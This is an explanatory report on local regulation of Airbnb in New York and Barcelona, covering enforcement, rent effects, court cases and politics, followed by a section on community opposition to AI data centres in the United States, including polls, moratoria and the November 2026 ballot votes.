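City rules had limited short stays in homes since the late 1960s. They allowed no more than two paying guests, who had to share the home with its permanent occupants, according to the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. The state's Multiple Dwelling Law, which covers buildings with three or more flats, was less strict, and in 2009 an appeal court allowed some owners to go on letting a minority of their flats to tourists. The legislature closed this gap in 2010 by forbidding anyone to let a whole flat in such a building for less than 30 days. Lawmakers aimed the rule mainly at landlords who ran unlicensed hotels, but it also applied to tenants who let their flats while on holiday, and many hosts ignored it.

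In autumn 2013 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, demanded the records of about 15,000 Airbnb hosts, and Airbnb refused. A host named Mishelle Farer started an online petition asking the legislature to change the 2010 law, and Peers, a group that Airbnb had helped to found, promoted it. More than 200,000 people signed, but anyone online could sign, so it is impossible to tell how many of them voted in New York. The legislature did not change the law.

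A judge rejected Schneiderman's demand as too broad in May 2014. Schneiderman wrote a narrower one, and Airbnb agreed that month to hand over anonymised data. His office published its analysis in October. It found that 25,532 of the 35,354 homes let for short stays, or 72 per cent, were illegal under state or city law, according to Consumerist's *NY Attorney General* (2014). Airbnb's business in the city nearly doubled every year over the period the data covered, January 2010 to June 2014, according to Courthouse News' *Report Says Most Airbnb Rentals in N.Y.C. Illegal*. Most hosts had offered only one or two homes, which fitted Airbnb's description of them as ordinary people sharing where they lived. But a small number of commercial operators accounted for a third of the lets and a similar share of the revenue, according to DW's *Airbnb listings mostly illegal* (2014). One of them took in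 $6.8 million in less than five years.

Inspectors could not use anonymised data to find a particular flat. Airbnb showed officials and journalists a selection of its New York data in December 2015. Critics soon found that the company had removed more than 1,000 listings shortly before sharing the data, which made commercial hosts look less common than they had been.

### Why fining hosts failed

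In October 2016 Governor Andrew Cuomo signed a state law that targeted advertising rather than the stays themselves, with fines of up to $7,500 for anyone who advertised an illegal let. The day before, the head of a company with four New York hotels had told investors that the law "should be a big boost in the arm for the business", according to the Institute for Justice's *Hotel Boss Brags NYC's New Airbnb Ban Will Let Them Charge Higher* (2016). Airbnb sued, then dropped the case when the city promised to fine only hosts, not the company.

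In 2018 the City Council passed a law that required booking sites to send the city their hosts' names and addresses every month. Airbnb had campaigned harshly against it, publishing the donations that council members had received from the hotel industry and its union and urging them to "cut the puppet strings", Fortune (2018) reported. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019. He found that demanding so many private business records, without suspicion of any particular host, probably violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A settlement the next year gave the city a narrower set of reports.

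Inspectors relied heavily on complaints. New Yorkers filed 11,934 complaints about illegal short lets between 2017 and 2021, and the city issued about 15,000 violations, according to Hell Gate, a local news site. One inspection could produce several violations, so there were fewer flats involved than violations. The city estimates that illegal lets occupied as many as 18,000 homes by 2018. When one host had to stop, another could start the next day, and Airbnb was not obliged to check whether the new listing was legal.

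### How Local Law 18 works

The Council passed Local Law 18 in December 2021, and it became law the following month without the mayor's signature. It requires anyone who offers a home for stays of less than 30 days to register it with the Office of Special Enforcement, the mayor's unit that deals with illegal hotels (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 18*, 2022).

An applicant for registration must be a person, not a company, and must live in the home permanently. Tenants must certify that their lease does not forbid hosting. Applicants must also list every existing advertisement for the home and state which parts of the home guests may use. The office checks city records for uncorrected safety violations, and it cannot register public housing or rent-regulated flats. Landlords can also put whole buildings on a prohibited list, and owners and managers have listed more than 14,000.

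Once registered, hosts must put their registration number in every advertisement, post a diagram of the exits in the home, and keep records of their lets for seven years. The older limits on guests still apply, so hosts must be present during the stay. Guests must have access to the whole home, so hosts may not lock bedroom doors. The fine for letting an unregistered home is up to $5,000 or three times the revenue from the let, whichever is less.

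Before a booking site collects any fee for a short let, it must also send the details to a city database, which checks that the registration is valid and that the host's name, the address and the web link all match. If the listing passes, the site receives a confirmation number, which it must later report to the city. A site faces a penalty of up to $1,500 for each fee it collects without this check, or up to three times the fee if it can show what the fee was. Hotels do not register, but sites must check that a building is on the city's list of places that may take short-stay guests.

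The duty on booking sites worked because the city no longer had to find illegal lets itself. Hosts could previously earn money from an illegal let until an inspector proved that it was illegal, but now they must prove that a let is legal before they can earn anything from it through Airbnb. The city has to monitor a few large companies with computerised records instead of thousands of hosts, who could deny breaking the law when inspectors visited. The law also avoided legal problems that had helped Airbnb in the past. Hosts give the city their details when they register, so the city does not need to demand them from the company. Federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Local Law 18 penalises sites for taking unlawful fees, not for displaying listings. San Francisco had used the same approach, and a federal judge refused to block it in 2016.

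Airbnb sued New York in 2023 over what it called a "de facto ban", and a judge dismissed the case that August. Applications then flooded in, according to Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law*, some from people who did not seem to know that basements and rent-regulated flats were ineligible. Enforcement began on 5 September 2023. Christian Klossner, who runs the enforcement office, says the law "is not a ban; it simply prevents rentals that were already illegal". He is right about the legal text, since the law mostly added a way to enforce existing rules, but for hosts whom those rules had never affected, the effect was the same as a ban.

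### What happened to the flats and the rents

Short-term Airbnb listings fell from almost 13,000 in March 2023 to around 1,600 in 2026, according to *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* on the blog datastream. The hotel workers' union and Airbnb both put the fall at 92 per cent. Some published totals for 2023 are much higher, such as Reason's (2025) 38,500 units, but they probably include flats let by the month. In March 2024 Airbnb still had more than 34,000 New York listings for stays of 30 days or more, and fewer than 5,000 for shorter stays, according to figures from the campaign group Inside Airbnb in The Bergen Record (2024).

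The blog followed the banned listings until January 2024 and found that 44 per cent had left Airbnb, 42 per cent had switched to stays of at least 30 nights, 7 per cent had become private rooms, and 7 per cent were still taking short stays. Some of the monthly lets may house contract nurses or people between leases, but a furnished monthly let is of little use to a family looking for a permanent home. The switch to monthly lets undermines the union's statement that the law returned "tens of thousands of apartments" to the housing market.

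To test the law's effect on rents, the blog's analysis compared neighbourhoods that had many whole-home Airbnb lets before the law with neighbourhoods in the same borough that had few. It used asking rents from the property sites Zillow and StreetEasy and allowed for new construction. If the law had lowered rents, asking rents should have grown more slowly after September 2023 in the neighbourhoods that had many lets. The best estimate was that the law saved a typical renter $52 a year, but the margin of error ran from an extra cost of $71 to a saving of $175, so the law may have had no effect.

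A comparison between neighbourhoods will miss any effect that spreads across the whole city. If a tenant moves into a former Airbnb in Midtown, one fewer person is looking for a flat in Queens, and rents may ease in both places. But the citywide effect cannot have been large either. Short lets made up 0.59 per cent of the city's rental homes, or about as many homes as the city normally builds in five months. Airbnb's *NYC's rules one year later* cited record rents as proof that the law had failed. This is weak evidence, because rents could rise and still be slightly lower than they would have been without the law.

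The main source for hosts' total lost income is *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a study of the law by economists whom Airbnb paid. They estimated that hosts lost $197 million after expenses and tax in the first year, or about $7,900 each for 25,000 hosts. They compared that year with the one before, which attributes the whole fall to the law, and the number of hosts is their own calculation from the lost bookings.

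These losses fell on areas that tourists seldom visit. Cambria Heights, in south-east Queens near Kennedy airport, had the highest density of short lets of any neighbourhood, and many hosts there were homeowners with a spare floor. In the poorest fifth of postal districts, where 89 per cent of residents are non-white, the income from a lost listing equalled almost six months of the local median income, compared with about two months in the richest fifth.

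### Hotel prices and New Jersey

Hotels gained from the law, though researchers disagree about how much. A paper in the *European Journal of Political Economy* found that the law raised hotel prices by up to $19 a night and brought hotels an extra $2.9 billion in 18 months, according to Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025). These figures are hard to reconcile, because the city had between 121,500 and 135,000 hotel rooms, and at the recent occupancy of about 84 per cent, an extra $19 a night would bring in little more than $1 billion over 18 months. A 2024 draft by Marsella, Wagner and colleagues put the price rise at 14.4 per cent, or roughly $40 a night, which would bring the total closer to $2.9 billion.

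Hotel prices were also rising because the city had filled many hotels with migrants and homeless people, and because developers had needed a special permit for any new hotel since 2021. Nobody applied for one in the rule's first year, according to City Journal, a magazine that favours free markets. Earlier evidence suggests that restrictions on short-term rentals had some effect too. Zeng and Sakakibara, whose research UCLA Anderson Review described, studied hotel prices in New York and New Jersey from 2013 to 2019, a period that included New York State's 2016 crackdown. Cheaper and smaller hotels benefited most. Those with fewer than 75 rooms that raised their prices gained an average of 6.2 per cent in revenue.

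Some visitors stayed in New Jersey instead. Demand for short lets in New York was 46.1 per cent lower in December 2023 than a year earlier, while demand in Newark and Jersey City had grown by more than half, according to Skift's *Airbnb Defacto Ban in NYC Spurs 'Staggering' Gains in New Jersey* (2024), which used data from AirDNA. By 2026 the blog estimated that hosts in those two cities were taking about $45 million a year that would previously have gone to New York hosts, out of the roughly $290 million that short lets had grossed in New York. Most of the lost trade therefore went outside those two cities, or visitors stopped coming.

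### The two coalitions

Hotel owners and the Hotel Trades Council, the hotel workers' union, are usually opponents in pay negotiations, but both wanted Airbnb restricted. The union feared for the jobs of about 40,000 members. Tenant groups, the Legal Aid Society and other housing campaigners joined them because they wanted flats kept for residents. Hotels alone would have looked like incumbents protecting their prices, as taxi owners had in the 2015 dispute with Uber. Support from tenants and hotel workers let them present the law as a defence of homes and jobs.

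Boing Boing also reported that hotels outspent Airbnb on lobbying by 20 to 1 in 2023. The Council had passed Local Law 18 more than a year earlier, so that spending cannot explain the vote, though it may have helped protect the law afterwards.

Airbnb's most persuasive allies have been small landlords, particularly owners of one- or two-family houses who want to let part of the building, or all of it while they are away. A contributor to City Limits, a New York news site, described them as working families who need the income for their mortgages. Opponents reply that investors would also use an exemption for these houses. Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) argued in *Homes, Not Hotels*, a report for the anti-poverty charity Community Service Society, that letting such houses without a resident host would raise their price and push up rents. The small effect of removing about 11,000 lets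 cannot settle the dispute, because more than 900,000 of the city's homes are in one- and two-family houses.

### Attempts to loosen the law

Two council bills would have let owners of these houses host while they were away. In 2025 Airbnb put $5 million into a political fund to support sympathetic candidates, making it the biggest spender in the city's elections at that point, according to Gothamist's *Locked out of NYC, Airbnb is now single largest spender*. Hundreds of hotel workers and tenants rallied against the bills that November, and both expired at the end of the year without a committee vote. The mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, said the city's housing laws "are not for sale", according to the Hotel Trades Council union's *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* (2025).

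In March 2026 Airbnb asked for a two-month pause in the rules during the football World Cup, and council leaders refused. A new bill entered committee on 30 April. It covers only owner-occupied one- and two-family homes, and would allow up to four guests, locked private rooms and rentals while the owner is away.

The number of registered hosts has grown slowly, from 1,211 approvals by January 2024 to more than 3,500 in the summer of 2026. In the latest year, the city revoked registrations for the first time, cancelling 17 for false statements.

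On 30 November 2026 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed letting people rent out their main home if their lease allows it, with Airbnb collecting the hotel taxes. Rooms at more than $1,000 a night had just made the news, though the average rate over the year to March was about $336 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals*). Mamdani's administration turned him down within days (Chu, 2026, *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push*), and the council bill is still in committee.

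## Airbnb in Barcelona

In Barcelona, people who lived next door to tourist flats led the opposition to Airbnb, and many of them wanted fewer hotels too. In New York, hotel owners and hotel workers did much of the campaigning against the company.

The protests began in August 2014 in Barceloneta, an old fishing district beside the beach. Three Italian tourists, from a group that had rented a flat there for a bachelor party, wandered around the neighbourhood naked in daylight. A photograph of them appeared in newspapers around the world. Residents came out over the next few evenings to chant and bang pots. Fortune (2015) put the turnout at several thousand, while The Local reported up to 100 people at one demonstration.

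The photograph drew attention to drunken tourists, but many of the protesters were angrier about the flats. One of their slogans was "We're not fighting drunken tourism, we're fighting to close down tourist apartments". A resident quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drunk, naked tourists aggravating Barcelona residents* wanted no tourist flats in the neighbourhood, "with or without licenses". Another told The Local that owners were speculating with the flats and driving up rents.

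Since 2012 Catalan law has required a permit for any flat let to tourists. Residents said that several hundred flats in Barceloneta took visitors but only about 70 had permits, according to The Irish Times' *Barcelona demonstrates against ‘booze tourism’*. The mayor, Xavier Trias, declared "war" on the illegal flats (Sinkeviciute, 2014), and inspectors ordered 35 to close in two days. This did not satisfy residents who wanted the legal flats closed as well. They protested again the following summer, even though the city had revoked some licences in the meantime.

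### The licence freeze and the fines

In 2015 the city elected Ada Colau, a former campaigner against evictions, as mayor. She extended a moratorium on new tourist-flat licences, and in January 2017 the council wrote the freeze into a plan that also barred new hotels from the most crowded districts. That month thousands of people marched down La Rambla, the city's main tourist street, and occupied the entrance to a hotel, according to GBH's *For Barcelona, tourism boom comes at high cost* (2017). Hotels stood to gain from a shortage of tourist flats, but the protesters opposed them too. In the council's 2017 opinion poll, respondents ranked tourism as the city's biggest problem.

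In December 2015 Colau's council also fined Airbnb and its rival HomeAway €60,000 each, after using software to find 1,891 Airbnb listings without permits, according to *Barcelona city hall fines Airbnb, Homeaway* (2015). Airbnb's fine came to about €32 per unlicensed listing, less than half the average price of a night in an Airbnb in the city. Less than a year later the council counted 3,812 unlicensed listings on Airbnb and raised the fines to €600,000 each, as TimesLIVE's *Barcelona to fine Airbnb & HomeAway R9 million each* (2016) reported. Airbnb said it would appeal, and told Travel Weekly that it spread the benefits of tourism to middle-class families and that Barcelona needed clear rules on home-sharing.

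Inspections probably did more than the fines to curb Airbnb listings. The city rarely enforced its permit rules until 2016, when it sharply increased inspections, and listings stopped growing that year. In December 2025 Spain's consumer ministry fined Airbnb a much larger sum, €64 million, for advertising unlicensed homes.

### The plan for 2028

In November 2023 the Catalan government issued an emergency decree covering 262 towns and cities with housing problems or many tourist flats. The decree requires tourist flats to have a five-year planning licence, which a council can grant only if its planning rules expressly allow such flats. Owners who already had a permit could continue until 9 November 2028.

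On 21 June 2024 Jaume Collboni, the Socialist who had succeeded Colau, announced that Barcelona's planning rules would not allow tourist flats. All existing licences will therefore lapse, so the city does not have to revoke any. There were 10,101 licences at the time and 10,627 by October 2026, despite the freeze. Collboni justified the plan by pointing out that rents had risen 68 per cent and purchase prices 38 per cent in ten years, according to Spain in English's *Barcelona wants to revoke all city’s 10,101 tourist apartment licences* (2024).

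The protests that made Barcelona famous for its hostility to tourists came two weeks after Collboni's decision, so they cannot have caused it, though ten years of neighbourhood campaigning may well have influenced it. On 6 July 2024 about 2,800 people, by the police count, marched through the centre to demand limits on tourism, and some of them sprayed visitors with water pistols. Tens of thousands had marched in the Canary Islands that April, and in June 2025 activists in several southern European cities protested on the same day. A march in Barcelona for cheaper housing in November 2024 drew about 22,000 people by the police count, far more than the July march against tourism.

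### The legal contest

More than 50 members of parliament from the conservative People's Party challenged the decree in Spain's Constitutional Court. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 64/2025, de 13 de marzo de 2025* (2025) sets out their eight objections. One was that no emergency justified a decree, because tourist flats had been common for years and the measure would not close any for at least five more. Another was that the decree expropriated owners by taking away a valuable right without paying for it.

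The court rejected the challenge in March 2025. The judges held that an owner who can no longer let to tourists still owns the flat, and can live in it or let it to a resident. They also found that the five-year period considerably reduced the owners' loss, since nobody could open a competing flat in the meantime. Two judges dissented, calling the court's reasoning on expropriation "somewhat obscure" and saying that it had not examined why one group of owners should bear the cost, according to Ara's *Constitutional Court hits multi-million-dollar claims for the closure of tourist apartments* (2025).

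The ruling weakened a separate claim by owners for €4.28 billion in compensation from the Catalan government. Apartur, the trade association for Barcelona's tourist flats, said it would continue with that claim and with a complaint to the European Commission.

Apartur's director, Marian Muro, said in June 2026 that the plan would eliminate 40,000 jobs (Castán, 2026), or about four for every licensed flat. The flats alone seem unlikely to employ so many people, so the figure presumably includes jobs in shops and restaurants that depend on the guests. Those jobs would disappear only if the guests stopped coming, and some guests would stay in hotels instead.

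In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law on affordable housing that would let authorities restrict short-term rentals in areas where housing is under severe pressure. Authorities would have to show that the rentals had harmed the supply or affordability of homes for at least three years before the restriction. Laia Bonet, the deputy mayor, took the proposal as approval of Barcelona's plan. But Muro told followers on LinkedIn that it left the plan without legal cover, according to Tot Barcelona's *L’Ajuntament diu que la Comissió Europea avala la decisió d’eliminar els pisos* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text and may change it.

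According to El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026), Collboni was standing by the 2028 date as of 4 December 2026, but the decree allows exceptional extensions of up to five years, so some flats could operate until 2033. Barcelona elects a new council in May 2027, and a different majority could change the planning rules before the licences expire.

### Do tourist flats raise rents?

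Residents' main claim is that tourist flats push up rents. Owners do have a reason to switch from tenants to tourists. In 2015 the average rent in Barcelona was €735 a month and the average Airbnb cost €71 a night, so a flat could earn a month's rent in about ten nights.

But rents and Airbnb listings can rise together even if neither affects the other. When an area becomes fashionable, more people want to live there and more tourists want to stay there. Researchers therefore have to separate Airbnb's effect on rents from the effect of the area's growing popularity.

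Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2019), in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, did this for the whole United States, using Airbnb listings from 2012 to 2016. In the raw data, a zip code with 1 per cent more listings had rents about 0.1 per cent higher. They first removed the effects of permanent differences between zip codes and of any change that affected a whole metropolitan area in a given month. They then looked for something that would increase Airbnb listings in an area without directly affecting its rents.

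Barron and colleagues used two measures to predict the growth in Airbnb listings. The number of worldwide Google searches for Airbnb, which rose mostly because people were discovering the site, predicted when listings would appear. The number of restaurants, hotels and similar businesses in each zip code in 2010, a sign of how attractive the area was to tourists, predicted where. They then used only the growth in listings that the two measures together could predict, a technique called an instrumental variable.

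By this method, a 1 per cent increase in listings raised rents by 0.018 per cent and house prices by 0.026 per cent in a typical zip code. More than four-fifths of the raw relationship between listings and rents therefore came from something other than Airbnb. The remaining effect was still substantial because listings were growing so quickly. The published version of *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents* estimates that Airbnb added $9 to the monthly rent each year in the median zip code, about one-fifth of the actual increase.

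The method would overstate Airbnb's effect if areas with many restaurants became more attractive to residents while Airbnb was spreading. Barron and colleagues could not rule this out completely, but other results support their explanation. Airbnb did not change the total number of homes, but it reduced the number available to long-term tenants. Its effect on rents was also larger where fewer people owned their homes, as one would expect if landlords were switching from long-term tenants to tourists.

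### The evidence from Barcelona

Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues (2020), in *Do short-term rental platforms affect housing markets?*, studied 221 small neighbourhoods of Barcelona, with about 7,000 people in each. The city council helped to fund the work. They used four methods, because each has different weaknesses:

- They compared changes in rents between neighbourhoods with more and less Airbnb growth, allowing for differences in income, age, unemployment and other characteristics.
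- They used an instrumental variable like the American one, based on Google searches for "Airbnb Barcelona" and each neighbourhood's distance from the main tourist sights.
- They checked whether rents were already rising faster in the neighbourhoods that later had the most Airbnbs. Before 2013 they were not, but from 2014 they were.
- They looked separately at the area around the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's unfinished church. It attracts huge numbers of tourists but lies outside the old centre, and its residents' incomes had not been rising relative to the rest of the city before Airbnb arrived.

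All four methods indicated that Airbnb raised rents. In the main estimate, 100 more listings in a neighbourhood raised rents by 3.5 per cent. The Sagrada Família estimate was 9.5 per cent, but its margin of error included the main estimate. The number of households also fell by 2.4 per cent for every 100 listings. Gentrification alone would not normally reduce the number of households, so the fall is good evidence that tourists were replacing residents.

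An average neighbourhood had 54 Airbnb listings in 2016, which raised rents by about 1.9 per cent, or about €14 a month for a tenant paying the average €735. The tenth of neighbourhoods with the most Airbnbs had about 200 listings each, which raised rents by 7 per cent, or about €51 a month on the same rent. Airbnb also raised sale prices in those neighbourhoods by 17 per cent, because buyers were paying for the chance to earn money from tourists as well as for the home. This helps to explain why owners want so much compensation.

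These figures may be too low because they miss any effect that spreads across the whole city, as does the comparison of New York neighbourhoods after Local Law 18. Garcia-López and colleagues cite Sophie Calder-Wang, who found that Airbnb raised rents in New York even in areas with few listings.

### Does housing supply matter more?

Apartur argues that closing Barcelona's tourist flats cannot solve the housing crisis because they make up only about 1 per cent of the city's homes. It attributes rising rents to a shortage of homes and says the remedy is to build more.

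The Barcelona study largely supports the first part of this argument. Average asking rents per square metre rose by 39 per cent between 2012 and 2016, as the economy recovered from the financial crisis, and Airbnb accounted for about 2 percentage points of that. Even if the true effect were three times as large, most of the increase would have had other causes. Garcia-López and colleagues also concluded that Airbnb could not explain most of the rise in the city's rents. In the neighbourhoods with the most Airbnbs, rents rose by 56 per cent, and Airbnb accounted for about 7 points, so the residents of Barceloneta had good grounds to say that tourist flats were making their own neighbourhood more expensive.

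The council replies that turning tourist flats back into homes also increases the supply, without waiting for builders. That is true, but the gain can happen only once, and the city cannot count on all 10,600 flats because no rule obliges the owners to let them to residents. Owners could sell them, use them as second homes or let them by the month, as many hosts in New York did after Local Law 18.

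The Barcelona estimates give a rough idea of what the plan might achieve. The 10,600 flats average about 45 per neighbourhood. If every one went to a resident, and closing a flat lowered rents by as much as opening it had raised them, average rents would fall by about 1.6 per cent, or €12 a month on a rent of €735. Rents would fall more in the neighbourhoods with the most tourist flats, where residents would also have quieter stairwells.

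### The EU's data rules

Since 20 May 2026, an EU regulation has given authorities across the Union a common way to find out who is letting homes to visitors. A city that wants to receive data from booking sites must have an online registration system, and the process works in four steps:

1. A host enters the address, the type of home and the maximum number of guests, and receives a registration number automatically.
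2. The host gives the number to the booking site, which must show it in the listing and carry out random checks.
3. The site sends the authorities the number of nights and guests for each home, usually once a month, through a single national system.
4. If the details are false, the authorities can suspend the number and order sites to remove the listing.

The regulation leaves national and local governments to decide whether to ban or limit short-term rentals, although EU law on services requires such limits to be justified and proportionate. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of long-term homes could justify requiring a permit. A town without limits can use the data to see how many visitors are staying in private homes, and Barcelona could use it to look for flats still taking tourists after their licences expire.

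The regulation also puts less responsibility on booking sites than New York's rules do, since the sites do not have to verify every booking before collecting a fee. EU governments have less freedom to regulate Airbnb itself than Uber, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Airbnb was an online service, whereas it had classed Uber as transport. One reason for the Airbnb ruling was that hosts set their own prices.

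## Opposition to AI data centres

People who dislike AI can't ask their council to stop licensing chatbots, as people in Barcelona could with tourist flats, because releasing a chatbot doesn't require a licence. But the data centres that train and run AI models need land zoned for industry, a large electricity supply, permission to build and, in many cases, water for cooling. American data centres typically need no federal permit, so state and local governments make most of these decisions, as Hunter (2026) explains in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*.

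The buildings are also hard to ignore. According to the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, one complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, takes a minute and 42 seconds to pass at 70 miles an hour, which works out to about two miles. Residents with no influence over national AI policy can speak at a zoning hearing to the people who will vote on the site. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted in Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026), said that blocking data centres gave voters a tangible way to fight back.

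### What the polls found

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that national polls had found a little under half of Americans willing to support a data centre in their area, but six months later support was closer to 20 per cent. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June 2026 found that 57 per cent opposed a data centre in their community and 14 per cent were okay with one nearby (EnergyNow, 2026). Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans were opposed.

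Other polls gave very different numbers. In Gallup's March survey, 71 per cent opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent of them strongly. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) reported that opposition to a local nuclear power plant has never passed 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001. But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a May survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies. In that survey, 38 per cent would support a data centre near their home and 34 per cent would oppose it. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since fewer people will say they are opposed when a poll offers a neutral answer.

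The industry-friendly Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the consultancy Public First polled Americans on data centres and nine other kinds of development. Data centres came last, with 26 per cent in support, behind a power plant or electrical infrastructure with 35 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Almost half of respondents would rather leave nearby land undeveloped even if a data centre were its only viable use.

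### How many projects opposition has stopped

The totals depend heavily on whether delayed projects are counted along with blocked ones. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, from the security firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 data centres that local opposition had blocked or delayed between January and March, worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2026) gave Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 as at least 48, worth $156 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gave a count of 45 projects, worth $68 billion, for April to June 2026.

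Cancellations are much rarer. The news site Heatmap counted two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Most of the 2025 cancellations were in states that Donald Trump had won, often in suburbs and rural areas that usually welcome new industry, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*.

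The research firm Relae counted 16 data centre cancellations between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025, and valued the 16 projects at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of them and ended four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The research firm Cleanview listed 1,062 planned American data centres in June, so opposition ended roughly 1.5 per cent of planned projects in the quarter.

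The dollar values are uncertain because developers often announce projects before financing them or connecting them to the grid. The research firm SemiAnalysis accepts that projects are being delayed and cancelled but argues that some reports treat unfounded announcements as real projects and are wrong about how long construction takes. Opposition is only one cause of delay. Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, and Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* lists power shortages and permit problems among the reasons.

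### Local moratoria and New York's pause

By early November 2026 a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoria on data centres in force across 45 states. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, according to Hunter, but the lab had found only 28 for September. The moratoria usually last a year, and councils have extended at least 25 of them. Officials generally say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy.

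For developers, hundreds of local rules are harder to deal with than a few state ones. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, pointed out that companies have to lobby each government separately, while local opponents have a better chance of influencing the decision. Uber faced the same difficulty with city rules and escaped it by persuading state legislatures to take over regulation.

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to impose a statewide pause on large new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops the state from issuing environmental permits for a year to new data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Fifty megawatts is about the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 votes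 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

New York had few large data centres, so its governor was not taking on an established local industry (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, more than a third of its usual summer peak, though some of these would never have been built. AI advocates worried more that Democrats in other states would follow New York, according to Long and Webb (2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Maine's legislature had already voted for a statewide ban on new construction, but Maine's governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a particular project (Ipsos, *AI data centers are unpopular with most Americans*).

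### The November 2026 votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres. They approved 33 of the 34 measures that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them, which won an average of 20.2 per cent of the vote, according to Hunter. Some measures banned data centres and others set conditions. Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from companies that receive tax incentives, and Janesville, Wisconsin, required a public vote on any project worth more than $450 million at a former car factory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

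More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised, and the results are not a representative sample of national opinion. But many of the margins were too wide for good organisation alone to explain. Several Ohio towns and villages passed restrictions with 70 per cent or more of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, and a group that backed bans in ten Ohio communities won all ten. Political committees that support the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the midterms with little success.

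It is harder to say how much data centres affected the elections for office. The newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had promised moratoria, according to Mansoor. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reported an analysis by the group Humans First. But Republicans did badly across the country, so the swing is evidence that data centres mattered only if it was larger than in similar counties without projects.

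Only 3 per cent of voters told NBC News before the election that data centres were the country's most important issue, but a majority in the exit polls called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) suggests that opposing data centres no longer set these Democrats apart, because candidates in both parties had turned against them. Britschgi, who wrote the article, supports building data centres.

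### Saline Township, Michigan

A local refusal does not always stop a project. In 2025 the developer Related Digital proposed a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI on about 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, Michigan. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* reported that many residents opposed it, partly because of the loss of farmland. That September the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land.

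The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Michigan law forbids a local government to exclude a land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it. The township, which would have had to pay lawyers to fight a far richer opponent, settled within weeks. The settlement let the project go ahead. In return, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, and to use a cooling system that recycles its water. Construction of the $16 billion data centre began weeks after the vote, according to Fortune.

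The state's utility regulator approved the electricity contracts that December without the full hearing that Michigan's attorney general had wanted. Within about three months of their board's refusal, residents had lost control of both the land and the terms of the power supply. The board's vote may have helped the township get better terms, but Gradient Flow argues that a developer who wins this way is harmed politically, because people conclude that a rich enough company can override a democratic decision.

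Opponents elsewhere have tried to act earlier. In April 2026, Port Washington voters decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must ask them before creating a large tax-subsidy district, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Hunter found that many communities had passed restrictions with no project pending, including Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and Broken Arrow, Oklahoma.

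### Are the complaints justified?

Electricity bills are the most widespread worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 per cent were concerned that data centres would raise them, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. A data centre can raise other people's bills if the utility has to build power lines and generators and spreads the cost among all its customers, or if demand grows faster than supply and pushes up the wholesale price.

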